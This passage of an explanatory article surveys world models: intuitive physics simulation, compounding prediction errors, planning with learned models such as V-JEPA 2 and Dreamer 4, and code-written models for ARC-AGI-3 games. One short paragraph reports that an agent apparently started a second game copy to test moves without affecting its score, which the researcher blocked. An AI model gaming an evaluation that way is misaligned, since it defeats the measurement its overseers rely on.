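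This answer had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without the random shifts and forces, the correlation was only 0.64. People's judgements matched the exact physics 66% of the time. One delicately balanced tower stood under exact physics but fell in nearly every noisy run, and people rated it among the least stable.

Battaglia and colleagues chose the amounts of noise that best fitted these ratings, so the 0.92 partly reflects the fitting. They kept the same amounts for a second experiment, in which ten people judged which way towers would fall. For 89% of the towers, the average judgement was within 45 degrees of the model's. In a harder task, people imagined a bump to a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The correlation between the model's predictions and their judgements was 0.89 when they didn't know the direction of the bump and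 0.86 when an arrow showed it. Versions of the model that ignored obstacles on the table reached only 0.68 and 0.64. Combinations of simple features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks, also predicted people's judgements less well than the simulations did.

Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement rests on about three to seven runs. If the robot used five random paths to estimate its chance of reaching cell 5, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise for engineering but often good enough for everyday decisions such as where to put a cup.

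Brain imaging offers some further support. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that regions thought to handle physical reasoning respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones. The researchers expected this if the regions automatically simulate what happens next, because a stable scene leaves little to simulate.

### Where people's predictions do not fit

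Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but they argue that this is a small part of physical reasoning and that people can often answer without it. In one experiment they discuss, people watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and said which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation fitted most of the answers. But when the layout forced the ball to reach one target first whatever path it took, people knew this much sooner than the simulation predicted.

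People also make errors that a good physics engine wouldn't. When asked to draw the path of a pendulum bob after someone cuts the string, they often draw a curve of the wrong general shape. They do much better at placing a bucket to catch the bob. The physics is the same in both tasks, so Davis and Marcus infer that people use different methods for them. In an updated criticism, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus and colleagues add that there is no single "physics engine" that the brain could contain. Experts design different engines for different materials and purposes, and comparisons have found none that is best for everything.

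Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, tested a consequence of the theory that holds for any engine. Suppose someone estimates probabilities by counting simulated runs. Every run in which a cannonball hits a sphere and the sphere then lands on grass is also a run in which the sphere lands on grass, so the count for both events can't exceed the count for the landing. If people ran a separate small batch for each question, chance could make the estimate for both events higher in some answers, but not on average.

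The researchers showed people clips, about 0.7 seconds long, of a cannonball flying towards a falling sphere. People saw each important scene twice, well apart. They were asked once about the sphere landing on the grass, and once about the cannonball hitting the sphere and the sphere then landing on the grass. On average, they gave the pair of events the higher probability, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In a second experiment, the researchers tried three wordings in case people had misread the question, and found no difference between them. They used new kinds of scene in a third experiment.

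| Scene | People | Average rating for one event | Average rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| The same, with three wordings | 180 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| A ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| A standing tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.0% | 44.8% |

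*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found some kinds of scene that did not produce the mistake. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people are also inconsistent in other ways, because they lose track of which object is which and often reverse the order of physical events when they predict them.

A reply came from Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They proposed that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question about the cannonball makes people simulate it, but when the question mentions only the sphere, they include the cannonball with some probability q and otherwise leave it out. Let H be a hit and G the sphere landing on grass. The judged probability of G is then

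q × [ P(H) P(G | H) + (1 − P(H)) P(G | no H) ] + (1 − q) × P(G | no H)

Suppose the sphere is falling towards a hole, the cannonball hits it with probability 0.6, and it lands on grass with probability 0.8 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a hit followed by grass is 0.48. The true probability of grass is 0.52, but someone who includes the cannonball only half the time will estimate it at 0.31, lower than the probability of a hit followed by grass. By the same formula, the mistake should disappear if the sphere is already falling towards grass, because leaving out the cannonball no longer makes grass seem unlikely.

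Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes that varied the sphere's position and the cannonball's path. People rated each probability in the formula separately, so only q had to be fitted. The researchers report an excellent fit, including the size of the mistake. Their explanation suits scenes in which the shorter question leaves an object out. It is harder to apply to the standing tower, because the question of whether the tower will stay up already covers all of its blocks.

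Other researchers combine simulation with heuristics, or rules of thumb. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) observes that simulation does not fully explain people's behaviour in demanding or unfamiliar conditions, and suggests that they then use heuristics. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that general rules could also produce flexible predictions if they covered behaviour common to many scenes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) finds no strong consensus on simulation versus heuristics.

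A simulation may also start from the wrong state. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl, 2026) reports a bias toward physical stability in visual working memory. If people remember a tower as steadier than it was, even a perfect simulation that starts from that memory can give the wrong answer.

### How errors grow

The robot's predictions can go wrong in the same two ways, by starting from the wrong state or by using the wrong table to predict each step. Suppose its table gives each move a success rate of 0.9, when the true rate is 0.8. For three attempts from cell 3, the model gives a probability of 0.972, but the true probability is 0.896.

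| Attempts to move right from cell 3 | Model's chance of cell 5 | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.896 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.973 |

The error shrinks after the second attempt because the wall stops early arrivals while late ones catch up. In the middle of a thousand-cell corridor, no wall is near enough to correct the error, so it keeps growing by a tenth of a cell per attempt. After 100 attempts, the model predicts that the robot has moved 90 cells on average, but the true average is 80.

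Even rare errors become likely over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 39.5% after 50 steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and just over 50% after 69.

The same reasoning applies to the wrong table. For each attempt, we draw one random number between 0 and 1 and use it for both the real robot and the model. If the number is below 0.8, both moves succeed. If it is between 0.8 and 0.9, only the model's does, and if it is above 0.9, neither does. So the two runs separate with probability at most 0.1 per attempt, and the chance that they separate within three attempts is at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. None of the model's probabilities for those three attempts can be off by more than this. The actual error of 0.076 is smaller because many runs that separate still end in the same cell.

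For rewards, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work published in 2002. In a common form, it compares a model and a target with the same states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and R. Let εᵣ be the largest error in the expected reward for any state and action. Let εₚ be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the differences for all next states. Then, for any policy and starting state, the expected totals in the model and the target differ by at most

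εᵣ / (1 − γ) + γ × εₚ × R / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

At each step, the model can misjudge the reward by εᵣ and send up to εₚ/2 of the probability to the wrong states. Each unit of misplaced probability can change the later total by at most R/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever earn. Adding up these errors over all the steps, with later ones discounted, multiplies both by 1/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, the second term grows with about the square of that number. Ravindran and Barto's limit on the loss from planning with an averaged model is exactly twice this one, with the range of rewards in place of R, because an agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it rejects.

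Long rollouts can produce errors of this order. Suppose the robot stays at a post and earns a reward of 1 for each attempt, with γ = 0.99. The model omits a one per cent chance, on each attempt, that the robot tips over and never charges again. It predicts a total of 100, while the true expected total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The lemma's upper bound on the error is 99.

The lemma assumes that the errors are small for every state and action, or at least for those the policy can reach. It also assumes that the model starts in the right state, that this state is enough to predict what follows, and that the target's rules don't change. A learned model's error is usually measured as an average on data like its training data, which does not guarantee that any of these assumptions hold.

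### Chaos and unfamiliar states

The lemma is of little help when the state is a position or a temperature and chance plays no part. If a model predicts that a ball will stop a millimetre from where it really stops, it has given all of its probability to the wrong state, although the prediction is nearly right. It makes more sense to measure the distance between the predicted and the true states. Suppose the model is off by at most ε in one step from a correct state, and each step multiplies an existing gap by at most L. If eₙ is the gap after n steps, then

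eₙ₊₁ ≤ L × eₙ + ε

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L). When L is 1, the gap can grow by ε per step. The tide predictor's gears had this problem, since each turn of a slightly wrong gear added the same small error to the angle of a crank. When L is above 1, the gap can grow exponentially.

A simple rule shows how errors can grow exponentially. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.3 leads to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Someone who knows this rule perfectly but has measured the starting number only to one part in a million knows nothing useful about the result after 20 steps, because each step doubles the error and 2²⁰ is just over a million. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds only ten steps. The result after n steps can also be calculated directly, as the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number,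 but this multiplies the measurement error by 2ⁿ too.

Systems that magnify small differences in this way are chaotic, and the weather is one of them. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Some questions about a chaotic system can still be answered. Under the doubling rule, for almost every starting number, half of the steps fall below 0.5 in the long run, although nobody can say which ones.

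A rollout can also reach states that the model's builders never saw. Suppose the robot has the two default rules for moving right and left, but not the exceptions for the walls. The rules are right for eight of the ten pairs of cell and command. Yet for three attempts to move right from cell 3, they give a probability of 0.384 for ending in cell 5 and 0.512 for ending in cell 6, which doesn't exist. The rules would do fairly well in a test on random single moves, but this rollout moves toward the wall, where they are wrong.

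Learned models have a similar weakness. A slightly wrong prediction may be unlike anything in the training data, so training did little to determine what the model predicts from there, and the next error may be larger. *World Models* lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. More training data of the same kind may not help with rare events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that the most important ones, such as dangerous failures, may never appear in a fixed training set. Even hand-written simulators often behave very differently from real robots. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, as Davis and colleagues note.

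### Correcting a rollout with a new observation

Sailors and roboticists use dead reckoning to track a position from movements alone. According to the textbook section *Acting with Reasoning*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, slipping wheels and similar noise soon make such estimates useless. An agent can correct for this by combining each prediction with sensor readings. If it knows how often its movements and its sensor go wrong, it can do this with Bayes' rule, a procedure called filtering.

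In the corridor, after three attempts to move right, the robot predicted probabilities of 0.008 for cell 3, 0.096 for cell 4 and 0.896 for cell 5. If its sensor detects a post, the robot must be in cell 5. It would reach the same conclusion with the wrong table, so this observation removes the error completely. If a perfect sensor finds no post, the robot rules out cell 5 and rescales the other two probabilities, which gives 0.92 for cell 4. The wrong table gives 0.96, so some of the error remains.

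Now suppose the sensor misses a post one time in ten but never reports one that isn't there. A reading of "no post" then multiplies the probability of cell 5 by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. After rescaling, cell 4 has a probability of 0.50 and cell 5 has 0.46. The prediction strongly favored cell 5, but the reading counted against it, so the two cells are now almost equally likely and the robot would benefit from another reading.

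An observation corrects the model's current state but not its table. In the long corridor, the model with a success rate of 0.9 moves ahead of the real robot by an average of a tenth of a cell per attempt. If the robot can read its exact cell number every ten attempts, the average error never gets much above one cell, but it starts growing again after each reading. To correct the table, the robot would have to compare many predictions with what actually happened. Both corrections require contact with the corridor. Without it, the robot can only limit the error by predicting less far ahead. A rough prediction may still be useful. *Acting with Reasoning* gives the example of a route planned on a map, which helps an agent even though it doesn't specify every action.

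### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People often respond to forecasts about themselves, whereas the corridor doesn't respond to the robot's predictions, nor the sea to a tide table. Suppose that 70% of a city's commuters will drive over a certain bridge tomorrow if nobody makes an announcement. A forecaster who keeps this figure private will be right. But if the radio announces that a share x of commuters will use the bridge, some will avoid the crowd, and the share who actually use it will be, say, 0.9 − 0.8x. Announcing 70% then brings only 34% to the bridge, and announcing 34% brings about 63%.

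In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that a public forecast can be right. They looked for a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it, which mathematicians call a fixed point. In this example, the fixed point is 50%, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Their argument shows that such a forecast exists under quite general conditions. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, a correct forecast is a point where the reaction curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at an announcement of 0% or above it at 100%, because a share can't fall outside that range. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

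The argument requires that the outcome lies within fixed limits and that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Suppose all commuters drive over the bridge if the announced share is 60% or less, and none do if it is higher. The curve then jumps across the diagonal, and every announcement is wrong. Forecasts of a single choice often have this problem. If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever we predict, no prediction we tell them can be right.

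A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. A private forecast only requires knowing what people will do if left alone, but a public one also requires knowing how they will react to the announcement. The forecaster's model therefore needs the forecast as an input, just as the robot's model needs its commands as an input. To learn how people react, the forecaster may have to publish forecasts and watch what happens. *World Models* lists this feedback, under the name reflexivity, among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in business and finance.

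Several different forecasts may also each come true if published. If a bank's depositors hear that 5% of them will withdraw their money this week, they may stay calm, and 5% withdraw it. If they hear that 90% will, they may panic, and 90% withdraw it. Both forecasts would be equally accurate, but the second would ruin the bank, so the forecaster has to choose between them by their outcomes, as an agent chooses any other action.

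## How agents plan with a model

An agent that plans with a model usually does so in a loop. It proposes several sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and scores those results against its goal. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens, and plans again from there.

### The robot's last three moves

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and has enough charge for three more attempts to move. The post in cell 5 always works. The post in cell 1 works half the time, and the robot can only find out whether it is working by going there. The robot compares two plans, "keep moving right" and "keep moving left", by their chance of reaching a working post.

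Going right requires three successful moves, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Going left requires at least one successful move in three attempts and a working post, which has probability (1 − 0.2³) × 0.5 = 0.496. The robot therefore goes right. But if moves actually succeed with probability 0.7, going left is better.

| Chance that a move succeeds | Keep moving right | Keep moving left |
|---|---|---|
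| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.496 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.4865 |

A robot that estimates a success rate of 0.8 when the true rate is 0.7 loses about 14 percentage points. If it estimates 0.7 when the true rate is 0.8, it loses less than two. The plans are equally good when the success rate is about 0.79, so the choice depends only on whether the model's estimate is above or below that. If the true rate is 0.8, a robot with an estimate of 0.95 will choose the right plan, while one with an estimate of 0.78 will choose the wrong one even though its estimate is much closer.

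Both plans commit the robot to all three moves in advance. If it tries to move right and fails, it can no longer reach cell 5, but it can turn back and try for cell 1 with its last two moves. This succeeds with probability (1 − 0.2²) × 0.5 = 0.48. Including this option raises the value of starting right to 0.512 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.608.

Changing course also reduces the effect of the model's error. With a true success rate of 0.7, starting right and turning back after a failure gives 0.4795, and starting left gives 0.4865. The robot with the wrong table still picks the wrong first move, but now loses less than one percentage point.

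### Searching a tree of outcomes

To calculate 0.608, the robot has to work out what it would do after each possible result. In tree search, a program adds a branch for every action and every outcome, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It works backwards from these scores, averaging over the possible outcomes of each action and choosing the action with the best average.

The corridor has two commands with at most two outcomes each, so three moves give at most 4³ = 64 branches. Larger problems soon become unmanageable. A typical chess position has 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead gives about 1.5 million lines of play.

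Monte Carlo tree search examines only part of the tree. The program repeats four steps:

1. It follows the tree from the current position, preferring actions with a high average score but adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
2. When it leaves the part of the tree it has already built, it adds the new position.
3. It estimates the value of that position, either by playing on at random or by asking a trained network.
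4. It updates the average score of every action along the path.

After many repetitions, the program usually plays the action it has tried most often. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searched this way, using each game's known rules as its model. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaZero still needed reinforcement learning to improve its policy. MuZero runs the same kind of search in a model it has learned.

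### Replanning after each action

In model-predictive control, an agent plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from a new observation. The model therefore only has to be accurate over that short stretch.

A robot arm can move by any distance in any direction, so a planner can't list every possible action. One solution is the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random actions, scores each with the model, and keeps the best few. It then draws new actions from a distribution fitted to those few, and repeats this until the distribution settles around a good action.

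In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method to control robot arms with a joint-embedding model of the kind LeCun had proposed. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. The videos had no action data, so the model could not yet predict the effects of a robot's commands. To build a version that could, called V-JEPA 2-AC, they kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, with the arm's recorded movements as an extra input.

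The user gives the robot its goal as a picture. The planner encodes this picture and the current camera image as embeddings, then searches for the movement whose predicted result has the embedding closest to the goal's. It evaluates 800 candidate movements in each of ten rounds, which takes 16 seconds in total. The robot then moves its arm, takes a new camera image and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations that chooses movements without predicting their results. Each figure below covers ten trials in each laboratory.

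| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The systems also differ in design and training data, so the gaps don't measure the benefit of planning alone.

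A second comparison used the video generator Cosmos as the world model. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates. The agent reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, planning with V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

In that comparison, both planners planned only one action ahead. Planning a single step can't show that the arm must move towards a cup before carrying it elsewhere, so the experimenters supplied two intermediate pictures for each pick-and-place task. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the robot's base is often out of view, which leaves the model little information about which direction is "forward". Assran and colleagues say planning further ahead is difficult because prediction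 errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

Work from 2026 has changed both the predictor and the data. *Slot-JEPA* represents a scene as separate objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of attempts on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a new predictor raised its rate to 58.3%, so a good part of the gap came from how the model predicted the effects of actions. *RoboJEPA* keeps the V-JEPA encoder but trains its predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations, so its results can't be compared directly with those of V-JEPA 2-AC, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

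### Learning from imagined experience

Sixteen seconds is a long time to wait for each movement. An agent can instead do most of its planning in advance, by using the model to train a policy that then acts at once. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, was an early design of this kind. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* credits it with joining real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. After each real action, a simple version of Dyna does three things:

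1. It updates its estimate of the action's value from the reward and the next state.
2. It records the result in its model.
3. It picks several states and actions from its past, asks the model what would follow, and updates their values as if it had just acted.

Suppose moves always succeed, and the robot travels from cell 1 to cell 5, where it earns a reward of 1. All its values start at zero, and each new estimate fully replaces the old one. With γ = 0.9 and no model, the robot learns on the first trip only that moving right from cell 4 is worth 1. On the second trip it learns that moving right from cell 3 is worth 0.9, and it needs four trips to learn all four values. With Dyna, the robot can replay the moves from cells 3, 2 and 1 after a single trip and get 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 without moving again.

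Newer systems train the policy on whole imagined rollouts, in which the policy chooses the actions and the model predicts the rewards as well as the states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target that such systems use to judge an imagined state:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ × [ (1 − λ) × v(zₜ₊₁) + λ × Vₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, zₜ₊₁ is the next imagined state, and v is a separate estimate of the total reward that will follow that state. The target uses one predicted step and v for everything after it when λ = 0, and every predicted reward to the end of the rollout when λ = 1. Intermediate values give less weight to later steps, where the model's errors have had longer to grow.

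### Dreamer 4 and the diamond task

Dreamer 4 is a Google DeepMind agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. To get them, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version, Dreamer 3, also found diamonds, but it practised in the game for 100 million steps (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). Dreamer 4 learned from only 2,541 hours of recorded play by hired players (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

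The agent's training had three phases. In the first, one network learned to compress video frames, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. In the second phase, the agent learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they had completed each of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. In the third, the agent practised inside the model. Each simulated rollout began at a recorded moment and was scored by the agent's learned predictor of task completion. Training then made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected.

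Hafner and colleagues then ran the policy in 1,000 games of one hour each, every one in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. The best imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond. A version of Dreamer 4 without the third phase also did worse than the full agent, especially at the harder steps. This is better evidence than the Gemma 3 comparison that practice in the model helped.

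The model needed few recordings of actions. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model kept 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of picture quality, and 100% by another. It could learn from the remaining video how the game looks and changes, and used the labelled hours to learn what the keys and mouse do.

People also tried to carry out 16 small tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tried, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. The model's memory still covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The researchers also helped the agent with the long task by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate goals leading to the diamond.

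### Why planning finds a model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Suppose a planner compares ten equally good plans, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the winning plan's score will be too high by 0.15. With a thousand plans, it will be too high by 0.32. Searching the same model more thoroughly therefore makes the planner more likely to choose a plan because its score is too high.

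A single wrong entry can ruin a plan. Suppose only the post in cell 5 works, and the robot's table wrongly says that "move left" from cell 1 leads to cell 5. The other nine entries are correct, and a robot that always moves right would never encounter the mistake. But a robot that plans from cell 2 with three moves left finds that going left scores 0.96, because it only has to reach cell 1 within two attempts. Going right scores 0.512, so the robot goes left, and its actual chance of charging is zero.

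If the robot can try the plan and survive the failure, it discovers the mistake and can correct the table. A mistake may last much longer if the table wrongly shows a useful move as blocked, because the robot has no reason to make that move and so never learns that it works. In a version of Dyna, Sutton addressed this problem by adding a bonus for actions that the agent had not tried for a long time.

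Several remedies limit how far a planner can exploit an error:

- **Use several models.** Models trained on different samples of the data, or from different starting values, tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. If one of five tables has the false route to cell 5 and the others are right, going left scores only 0.192 on average. This doesn't help if all five models make the same mistake.
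- **Keep rollouts short.** A method called MBPO starts its rollouts from states that the agent has really visited and continues them for only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. The agent needs a separate estimate of what follows, and that estimate can be wrong too.
- **Penalise uncertainty.** MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data, replaces the predicted reward r with r − c × u, where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. If c is too small the planner still exploits errors, and if it is too large the agent avoids good actions that are merely unfamiliar.

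*Memento 3* (2026) picks one of several models at random to plan with, so that different models can guide exploration. An agent that can fail safely may learn more by acting where its models disagree, but a robot that could fall down a staircase should avoid acting where they disagree.

The two systems described earlier also stay close to their data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training videos. Hafner and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the one that imitated the players. They also trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra successful play they used for imitation. A model trained on too many successes may learn to predict success whatever the player does.

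As the policy improves, the model's training data can become a poorer match for the states the policy visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, one system it describes, therefore feeds the new policy's experience back into the model. An agent with only recorded data can't do this, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that its learning is limited by what the recordings cover. Sometimes it is better not to train a policy in the model at all. *Dream to Remember* (2026) decides against it for one of its models, which it judges too inaccurate.

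### Models written as programs

A neural network is harder to inspect than the robot's table because its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers. Some recent agents use a language model to write the world model as an ordinary computer program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two designs. WebDreamer uses a language model to predict the result of each possible click on a website. WorldCoder has a language model write a transition function in Python, which the agent can run repeatedly.

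*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests the second approach on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent's score depends on how few actions it uses compared with people. Rodionov's agent writes a program that predicts each frame of the game, checks the program against everything seen so far, and uses it to search for a winning sequence of actions. The agent then carries out the sequence one action at a time and stops as soon as a real frame differs from the predicted one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

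In an early trial, an agent seems to have found an easier way to predict the game. It started a second copy and tried out moves there without affecting its score. Rodionov blocked this and discarded the results.

Writing a program did not always help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first kept only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to keep simplifying it, and the fourth also had to check that it reproduced every recorded frame. The scores are averages over the 25 public games, out of 100.

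| Language model and effort | Description only | With a program | Also simplified | Also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The program alone lowered the score in three of the four settings, while the version with checking scored highest in all four. Each version played each game only once, so small differences may be chance. The version without a required program could still write short scripts. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the description-only version and the checked version completed every level. These games were public before that model came out, so the result may not carry over to new games.

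In another system from 2026 (Lai, Li and Liu, *Think Once, Act Fast*), a language model writes programs that predict one step ahead for a smaller, faster model. The system revises a program when a real outcome contradicts it. On one set of household tasks, the small model's success rate rose from 46% to 86%. But the small model also received written advice and a memory of past states, so the overall rates don't show how much the predictions helped.

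If an environment's rules exist as code, an agent may not need to run them to plan. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent the source code of simulated environments and had it write a policy directly. They report that these policies performed as well as or better than those learned by conventional reinforcement learning, with much less practice. Most real environments, like the harbour, don't come with such code.

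### Evidence from animals and people

Animals also seem to use knowledge of their surroundings that they gained before they needed it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the next day, these rats were making about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food every day.

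A learner that passes value back only one step per trip, like the robot without Dyna's replays, could not have improved at 14 choice points after a single meal. The rats had evidently learned something about the layout while there was no food to find. But they may not have stepped through routes in their heads. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learner that stores how often each place leads to each other place. When food appears somewhere, this learner can value every place at once without running a rollout.

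Brain recordings give more direct evidence of sequences. In a 2013 study, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats as they searched an open arena with 36 small wells. On alternate trials, the reward was in a "home" well that stayed the same for the day. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it stood to the home well. This path tended to match the route the rat then took, even when it had not made the trip from that starting point before.

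Although the sequences look like rollouts, a match between a sequence and a route doesn't prove that the rat used the sequence to choose the route. Results also differ between tasks. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that sequences in a maze task were unrelated to the rat's next choice. They more often represented places where the rat had previously found rewards or that it had not visited recently. This would fit a process that keeps memories up to date, much as Dyna's replays update its values.

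The standard test of whether people plan with a model has been the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a second screen X with probability 0.7 and otherwise to screen Y, while B leads to Y with probability 0.7 and otherwise to X. The person then makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the person benefits from continuing to learn.

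Repeating what worked and planning with a model lead to different choices when a reward follows an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on Y by chance and wins. A person who repeats what worked will choose A again, while a person who plans with a model will choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to Y. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices fell between these patterns, and concluded that people combine the two methods.

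Later researchers questioned what the task measures. Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without planning, by learning separate habits for periods when different screens pay best. In 2016 Wouter Kool and colleagues found that planning hardly increases a player's winnings in the original task. For example, if X pays 50% of the time and Y pays 60% of the time, choosing A wins 53% of the time and choosing B wins 57% of the time. People who don't plan in this task may therefore have decided that planning wasn't worth the effort.

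Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a different problem in 2020 by showing that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to be mixing planning with habit. When they gave people clearer instructions, nearly all choices fitted planning with the correct model. The mixture seen originally may therefore have come partly from people planning well with the wrong model, which is hard to distinguish from not planning by looking at choices alone.

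## Whether a capable agent must contain a model

People's choices in the two-step task don't show clearly whether they planned with a model. A proof could instead show that no agent can do certain tasks well without a model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a capable agent doesn't need an internal model. He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep consulting it through sensors instead of storing a description of it. His robots had several layers of control, each linking sensing fairly directly to action. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central map.

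The robot in the corridor can reach cell 5 from cell 2 by trying to move right until its sensor detects a post. If its wheels slip, it tries again. It will eventually get there whether its moves succeed eight times in ten or once in ten, so it doesn't need to know the success rate. Artificial life researchers have built many systems that do a task with no apparent model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

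This method doesn't help with the earlier example, in which the robot had to choose between two posts with charge for only three attempts. The better plan there depended on how often the robot's moves succeed. The robot can't test its wheels first, because each test uses up an attempt. If it reliably picks the better plan in corridors with different success rates, something inside it must depend on the success rate.

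### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the engineer Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A regulator responds to events in a system, and the event S and the response R together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

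Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome:

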